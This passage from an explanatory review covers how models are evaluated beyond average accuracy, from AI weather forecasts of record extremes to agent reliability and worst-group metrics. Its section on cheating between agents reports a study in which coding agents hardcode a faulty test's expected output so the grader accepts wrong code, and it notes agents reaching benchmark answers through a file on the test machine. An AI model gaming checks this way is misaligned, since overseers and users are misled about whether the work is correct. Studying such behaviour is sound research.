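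There is evidence for the last two. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, HRES predicted 43% of the wind records in ERA5 and GraphCast predicted 22%. But only 25% of the wind records that HRES predicted occurred, compared with 62% of those GraphCast predicted. A comparison restricted to days when records were broken leaves out all the false alarms.

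They also scored the same forecasts against two estimates of the actual weather, ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis, which is the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of two-day forecasts for records in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on ECMWF analysis | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
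| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Which model has the smallest error for heat depends on the choice of reference. HRES has the smallest error for wind with either reference, so the evidence that the AI models are weak on observed wind records looks stronger.

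Zhang and colleagues knew about both problems. Their main comparison scored HRES against the ECMWF analysis and the AI models against ERA5, but HRES also scored better than the AI models when everything was compared with the ECMWF analysis. It still did better when they accounted for false alarms, and when they selected cases in which the forecasts, rather than the outcomes, broke the record. Judging by the table, scoring everything against ERA5 might have given a different result for heat.

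### A score that counts every day

A fairer test asks for a probability distribution and scores it on every day, whether or not a record falls. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier score for every possible threshold z, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

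To concentrate on extremes, evaluators use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates only above a threshold t that they fix in advance:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

With t = 40 in the example, the full bell curve scores an average of 0.0084 degrees a day. The forecaster who always says 40.4 averages about 0.40, because each ordinary day now counts as a false alarm. But a forecaster who always says 38 and gives no chance of anything higher averages 0.0085, hardly worse than the perfect forecast, because days above 40°C are so rare that ignoring them barely raises the average. The score removes the reward for exaggeration, but an evaluator still has to check separately how forecasts perform on record-breaking days.

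*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to the single-number forecasts for 2020, after converting each model's numbers into probabilities with the same statistical method. For example, if temperatures above 40°C have often followed a forecast of 38°C, the converted forecast gives temperatures above 40°C a realistic probability. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested.

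The AI forecasts contained useful information about extremes, even where the predicted values were too mild. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they used for the evaluation, so the result shows the best the forecasts could achieve. Someone who reads the raw forecast, without the conversion, still sees 38. In a parallel study of 2022, they started all the models from the same analysis and scored them against it. With this setup, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.

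### AI ensembles and record heat

Newer AI systems need no conversion because they produce an ensemble, here a set of several dozen forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

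The AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every lead time from 12 hours to 5 days. At three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for predicting whether a heat record would be broken was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with between 9% and 21% for the AI ensembles. In London in July 2022, every physics-based member's forecast was too low even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

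A standard statistical correction can close some of that gap. Wessel and colleagues fitted one to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Applying it reduced the share of records above every member's forecast to between 9% and 16%. It also improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%, but the score was still worse than those of the AI ensembles.

The choice of reference mattered here too. These results use the ECMWF analysis, and only 51% of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in that analysis. Scored on ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. The AI ensembles again did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and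 GenCast's was 7% better.

Wessel and colleagues defined records in 2022 relative to 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of those records may have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1979 to 2021 as the baseline. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, and scored them mainly on ERA5. They also measured how far each new record went beyond the old one, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extremes.

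In two-day forecasts of heat, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's when the threshold was the old record, and 55% to 62% better when it was two units beyond that record. The advantage was smaller in ten-day forecasts but still grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record. For cold, the advantage generally persisted, but for most of the models it did not grow.

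The heat result, which appears to show the opposite of a cap, rests on very few events. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were more than two units beyond the old record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, but its overall score was better because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting skill, but it is different from predicting the extreme itself. The evidence from cold is more direct. On the 203 cold cases that were also more than two units beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 degrees, better than the physics-based ensemble's 0.74.

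Wind was harder for the AI systems. In forecasts two days ahead, at the old record, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble by 16% to 19%, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. In forecasts ten days ahead, at two units beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, another AI ensemble, were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every lead time and every distance beyond the record.

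### Cyclones in the right place, with winds too weak

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. FGN also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

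However, both AI models underestimated the peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Warnings based on the AI forecasts could lead people to evacuate the right stretch of coast but prepare for too mild a storm. The bias may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The AI models did preserve the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the ECMWF analysis.

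An evaluation on earlier storms showed that a global average score is a poor guide to how well a model predicts a cyclone's peak winds. GenCast and another AI model, FourCastNet 3, had almost the same CRPS worldwide. Around cyclones, GenCast's CRPS was 3% to 5% better for much of the forecast, yet its peak winds were further below the reference than FourCastNet 3's for about the first six days.

### What counts as new to a model

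The October 2026 studies show that AI ensembles can forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based ensemble. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, this does not settle whether learned models can extrapolate, because conditions that set a record in one place may be common elsewhere in a model's global training data. The United Kingdom first passed 40°C in July 2022, but much of the world's weather data comes from places where 40°C is common. In 2024, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast extreme rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. Messori and colleagues report that the researchers who studied the case attribute this success to similar events elsewhere in the data.

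That explanation fits FourCastNet's success with strong tropical cyclones in one ocean when its training data included them only in other oceans. The model failed when they were missing from the training data everywhere, even though the data included equally low pressures in other kinds of storm. Similar values in the training data are therefore not enough, and the data seem to need to include an event that works in the same way.

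A situation can also be new when every variable is within its training range. A temperature of 25°C and a foot of snow are each ordinary, but together they would be very strange. One definition of extrapolation covers some of these cases by including any point outside the smallest convex region that contains all the training data. Zhang and colleagues note an argument that, with very many variables, almost every test case is outside that region. Because the region takes too much computation to work out with that many variables, they used a simpler and stricter definition, which requires at least one variable to be outside its own training range. An alarm based on the first definition would go off constantly, while one based on the second would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

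Although FourCastNet failed beyond its training examples, another learned model has had some success. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen to generate rainstorms over southeast Texas. They left out the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of a withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated storms throughout the excluded range. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. But the instruction specified that the storm would be extreme, which is what a forecaster needs to find out. The result therefore supports using such models to plan flood defences more than to issue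 warnings.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage in forecasting records. Almost all the record tests they found used single-number forecasts, and the review does not include the October results because it left out preprints. They recommend that evaluators report results separately for extremes inside and outside the training range, and score all models against data independent of the models, such as station measurements.

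For other kinds of model, the removal experiment is the most useful part of this work, because it can separate extrapolation from recall of similar cases. For instance, a developer can withhold the most severe cases of a disease from every hospital in the training data, retrain the model and test it on those cases. Withholding them from only one hospital would test whether learning carries over between hospitals. The main obstacle is the computing needed for retraining. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because newer weather models need much more computing. Adding artificial extremes to the training data is a possible remedy for poor extrapolation, and *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a way to make them from ordinary cyclones. Sun and colleagues caution that such storms would have to fit realistically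 into the surrounding weather, or the model could learn to make unphysical predictions.

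## How language models and agents fail under stress

An AI agent can complete a task once and fail at an identical one later, whereas a weather model such as GraphCast gives essentially the same forecast whenever it starts from the same data. An agent works toward a goal in steps. Its language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a booking, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. A small difference at one step can therefore change all the later ones. A tool may also fail, a user may word a request oddly, or the conversation may grow very long, and the agent can still report that the job is done.

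### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose two agents handle changes to airline bookings. Agent A has a 90% chance of success each time it tries any task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A test that runs each task once would give both a score of about 90%.

To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times. Let p_t be an agent's chance of success on task t, and suppose the runs are independent. Two common measures are

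pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_t)^k,

pass^k = average over tasks of p_t^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Agents A and B both have an average accuracy of 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass@8 is almost 100% and its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. Any other agent with the same average accuracy has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

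Agent B is usually easier to manage. Once its developers know which tasks it fails, they can send those to a person. Agent A might fail on any task, so someone has to check all its work, although it will probably succeed if it retries a failed task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score called outcome consistency:

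C = average over tasks of (2p̂_t − 1)²,

where p̂_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Agent A's score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and agent B's is 1. These are the values after very many runs. With five runs per task, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/5 on average, so agent A would get about 0.71, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would get 0.20.

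An agent that fails consistently can also score high on outcome consistency, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

Real agents often resemble agent A more than agent B. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran each task three times. The number of tasks an agent solved at least once was two to three times the number it solved every time.

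### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Whether the outcome, the actions, their order and the cost stayed the same |
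| Robustness | Added tool faults, changed data formats or reworded the request | Accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | Had another language model look for broken rules in the record of each run | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm that could do |

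The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and a run succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

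For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request with typos, abbreviations and missing words typical of real users. The format changes were also superficial, such as changing a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and slightly renaming its field. For the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists an outcome consistency of 0.70 for an agent with 71.5% accuracy and 0.72 for one with 20.0%.

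Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but their robustness to rewording varied widely, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to how much freedom each task allows. Only a few sequences of actions are valid for an airline request, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open question, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on that search.

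Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, dropping the lowest-confidence runs raised most models' accuracy no more than dropping runs at random. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.5% of runs and lost no accuracy to faults or rewording, but its discrimination was only 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

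Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a customer might not notice.

### How hard was the fault test?

The good results on tool faults deserve some caution. In the published outline of the code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the experiments followed this outline, then at a 20% fault rate the agent received a fault on only about 2% of calls.

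About 90% of the injected faults were overt errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty data, which affected roughly 1 call in 500 after the retries. These faults are more likely to cause a silent failure. For example, an agent that gets an empty list of flights may tell the customer that there are none.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents under harsher conditions. Each call to a simulated service had up to a 60% chance of failing, through an error message or a delay of a few seconds. As the fault rate rose, the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three tries barely changed, but the share they completed all three times dropped sharply. Scoring only the best of three runs would therefore have made the faults seem nearly harmless. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main test, the gap between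 the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points.

The Princeton study has other limits. With only 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost 4 points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers tested only one agent design on each set of tasks, and a language model judged safety. Where they could, they set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, which removes a source of variation present in many real products. Before the final version, they also found in an audit that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test machine and through copies online. They closed the routes they found and reported results from the corrected setup.

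### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that separate measures would be redundant for a model that always succeeds, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that harder tasks will keep replacing the ones that agents master.

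How much the objection matters depends on how many times in a row an agent has to succeed. For an agent with average accuracy a that must succeed k times in a row, pass^k lies between a^k and a. At 90% accuracy and eight runs, that range is 43% to 90%. At 99% accuracy, it is 92% to 99%, and a separate measure of consistency adds little. But if the agent has to get the same task right 100 times, the range at 99% accuracy is 37% to 99%, so a company that runs a process every hour needs to know where in that range its agent falls.

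### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, without tools, on questions where people would expect near-perfect results. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The Google researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it. They collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models. Their strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers every question in a family correctly on all four of four attempts.

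| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times out of four | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

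The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try and averaged 86% on the strict score. Some of that drop is expected because the strict score requires all 16 answers to be right. If each answer were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

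GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model repeating its mistakes. Its score was almost the same whether it was graded on one try, on getting at least one of four tries right, or on getting all four right, so nearly all its mistakes were on questions it got wrong every time. Someone who checked one of its wrong answers by asking again would usually have got the same answer. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions where its answers varied.

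The ranking partly supports the objection about capability, because ordering the 18 models by accuracy on one try instead of the strict score swaps only two neighbouring pairs. The strict score shows how much less reliable a model can be when its accuracy is a few points lower, but it adds little for someone who only wants to pick the best model. A few of the failures were refusals, and counting those and other non-answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

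Another model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Most often, the tested models misjudged a position or direction in the image, or miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to help on visual questions. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on them only from 67% to 70%, compared with 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise.

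Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. Of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 39% included an expression of doubt or an alternative, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The study did not measure how often correct answers also included doubt, so these figures don't show whether users could rely on doubt as a sign of error.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after that selection. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt without tools, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 out of 16.

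### Long conversations

Each question in Humanity's First Exam starts a new conversation, but in ordinary use a model often works from a long record that includes its own earlier replies. For example, a user might ask a model to track a budget of 1,000, then report an invoice for 200. If the model replies that 700 is left instead of 800, and then subtracts the next invoice from 700, its new answer will be consistent with its last one but still 100 too low.

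*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests how a model's own earlier replies affect its later answers. In one experiment, the user revealed each of 48 arithmetic problems piece by piece over four to nine turns. At each turn, the model saw all the user's messages so far, either with or without its own earlier replies. Including the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the final answer from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

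The other experiment used 100-turn conversations. At each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the right answer. Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of three models and set the difficulty for each model so that all three started at about the same accuracy.

| Model | Released | Accuracy, turns 1–5 | Accuracy, turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with a correct summary |
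|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 2024 | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 61% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions do not explain the collapse, because accuracy after turn 20 was only 10% to 14% even in conversations where the questions stayed easy. When the model saw a short, correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation (last column), its accuracy on the easy conversations was 82% to 86%.

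The summary is shorter, leaves out the model's earlier replies and corrects any mistakes, so the experiment can't show which of these changes matters most. A summary written by the model itself might not work as well.

GPT-4o-mini's replies gave little sign that anything was wrong. Şenol sampled three replies at each turn and measured stability, or how similarly their reasoning was worded. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the three final answers fell more slowly than accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.64, and a score for contradictions within the reasoning got only slightly worse, from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can repeat a wrong balance in nearly the same words, so repeatability is poor evidence of correctness here.

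All the models in the long experiment are old or small, and current frontier models may do much better. Şenol tried to include a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest questions too accurately for the test to be informative. Testing stronger models would require harder conversations.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what happens when some of that work comes from reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

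The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. For example, the test might expect 7 when the right answer was 6. The agents were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned 7. The automatic check would then accept the code, although it was wrong and broke the rules.

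Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of these agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between agents working alone and agents in a team came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a better estimate of the effect of seeing one. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

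Catching the cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record still contained working code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

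Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the planted cheater at random, so differences between the networks may account for some of the gap.

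The evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating when they move on to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often such a cheat would start in a real team is unknown.

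Testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have put its cheating rate at 7%. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators also test agents while they can see other agents' graded work. For deployed teams of agents, Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and giving agents a way to get a wrong acceptance reversed. In one experiment, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

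## What to measure besides average accuracy

Suppose a post office uses a model to read handwritten postcodes on 10,000 letters a day. At 97% accuracy, the manager can expect about 300 mistakes a day, and nearly always between 250 and 350. Average accuracy is the right measure here because each mistake delays one letter by a day, the test letters came from the same sorting line, and mistakes are independent. In many other uses of machine learning, some errors do much more harm than others, the test data doesn't match the data in use, or failures happen together.

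Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do, which average accuracy ignores. Suppose two models each screen 1,000 patients for a disease and make 30 mistakes, so both are 97% accurate. The first raises 25 false alarms and misses 5 patients, and the second raises 5 false alarms and misses 25 patients. If missing a patient does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the first model does as much harm as 25 + 20 × 5 = 125 false alarms, and the second does as much as 5 + 20 × 25 = 505.

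The test mix may not match the mix in use, as when the road-sign model fell from 97% to 83% in a foggier region.

Failures can also cluster. Suppose the postcode reader is perfect on most days, but on 3% of days dirt on the camera lens makes it misread every letter. Its average accuracy is still 97%, but about once a month it misroutes a whole day's post. Different models can also fail on the same inputs, as the AI weather models did on record-breaking events. In one group of four similar questions in Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three only 11 times in total.

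### The worst group and the worst fraction

If an evaluator can sort the test cases into groups g, such as kinds of weather, the simplest alternative to the average is worst-group accuracy:

A_worst = min over g of P(f(x) = y | g).

This measure depends on a single group, however small. A less extreme measure is the average loss on the worst fraction q of cases:

R_q = max over h of (1/q) E[h(x) μ(x)], where E[h(x)] = q.

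Here μ(x) is the model's expected loss on cases with recorded features x, and h(x), between 0 and 1, is the share of those cases selected. The formula uses μ(x) rather than each case's own loss because an evaluator who could pick individual cases after seeing the results would pick the mistakes, and any model would look very bad.

The table compares two versions of the road-sign model on a test set with four kinds of weather and light.

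| | Share of test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, clear | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate, rain | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Error rate, night | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Error rate, fog | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Average accuracy | | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 60% | 85% |
| Error rate on the worst 5% | | 40% | 15% |
| Error rate on the worst 15% | | 14.7% | 11.7% |

Model B is safer for a buyer who doesn't know how much fog to expect. As q grows, the two models' error rates converge, and when q reaches 100%, both equal the ordinary error rate of 3.2%.

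Research datasets can show large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that standard training on Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, reached 98.1% average accuracy but 70.7% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, average accuracy was 95.3% and worst-group accuracy was 44.9%.

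Worst-group accuracy is still an average within the group, so it can fall if the group's makeup changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the smallest group. One training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but lost about 35% when the mix changed. An evaluator also has to know which groups to define. OODSelect tries to avoid this problem by searching for the subset directly.

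### Estimating a worst case from existing test data

A worst fraction chosen from all the recorded features can combine changes that have nothing to do with each other. If a hospital wants to know what would happen if its doctors ordered more blood tests, a worst case in which the patients are also older is not much help. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator hold some variables fixed. Z contains the variables whose distribution stays the same, such as age. W contains those that may change for a given Z, such as whether a doctor orders a test. V contains everything else. The data distribution is then

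P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z),

and only the middle factor changes. The method finds the worst fraction q as before, but it takes the same fraction from the patients at each value of Z. With q = 20%, it takes the worst 20% of the 40-year-olds, the worst 20% of the 70-year-olds and so on, so the mix of ages stays the same. The average loss on the selected patients is

R_q = E[η(Z) + (1/q) max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)],

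where η(Z) is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction from the rest. For model B in the table, with nothing held fixed and q = 15%, a cutoff of 5% works. Fog exceeds it by 10 points and night by 5, so the formula gives 5% + (0.05 × 10% + 0.10 × 5%)/0.15 = 11.7%.

With four kinds of weather, an evaluator can read μ from a table. But few patients share the same values when there are many medical measurements, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use machine learning to estimate μ and η. They divide the test data into parts and estimate μ and η for each part using models fitted on the other parts. They then correct the predicted losses of the selected patients using the losses that actually occurred. This correction limits the bias from small errors in μ and η and lets an evaluator calculate a confidence interval.

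The researchers tried the method on a sepsis diagnosis model trained at Hospital A. Using 10,000 held-out patients, they held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a lab test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. The worst 39% of Hospital A's patients also had a 23% ordering rate, so the researchers compared the model's estimated accuracy on them with its real accuracy at Hospital B and found the two roughly equal. In theory, the estimate is only a lower bound on accuracy after such a shift, so the close match also means that the real shift was near the worst one of its size.

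The model did worse where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, although doubling the rate at which they ordered tests lowered accuracy only slightly. But only 2.1% of the hospital's emergency visits involved sepsis, so a program that always answered "no sepsis" would be about 98% accurate. The method allows a loss that counts missed cases more heavily, which would have made the evaluation more informative.

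The estimate assumes that the relation between the chosen variables and everything else, P(V | W, Z), stays the same, which rules out many concept shifts. It also assumes that the learned estimates of μ and η become accurate fast enough as the data grow. The method can change how often a situation occurs, but it can't evaluate one that never occurs in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events that occur in an intensive care unit but never occur in an emergency department. Losses on small fractions of the data are also hard to estimate. The variance contains a factor of 1/q², and the learned estimates may smooth over rare cases with high losses, so the worst 1% may look better than it is.

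### Corrupting photographs on purpose

When the test data lack a condition, developers can sometimes simulate it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, including noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. Developers are not supposed to train on the corruptions, because the test should measure how well a model performs under conditions it was not trained on.

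Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If E_s,c is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

A model can lower its corruption error just by being more accurate on clear photographs. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clear photographs and 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, even though fog adds 36 points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error rate on clear photographs from its error rate on foggy ones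 before dividing. Here it is 36/36, or 100%. When they tested real networks, they found that relative robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet models.

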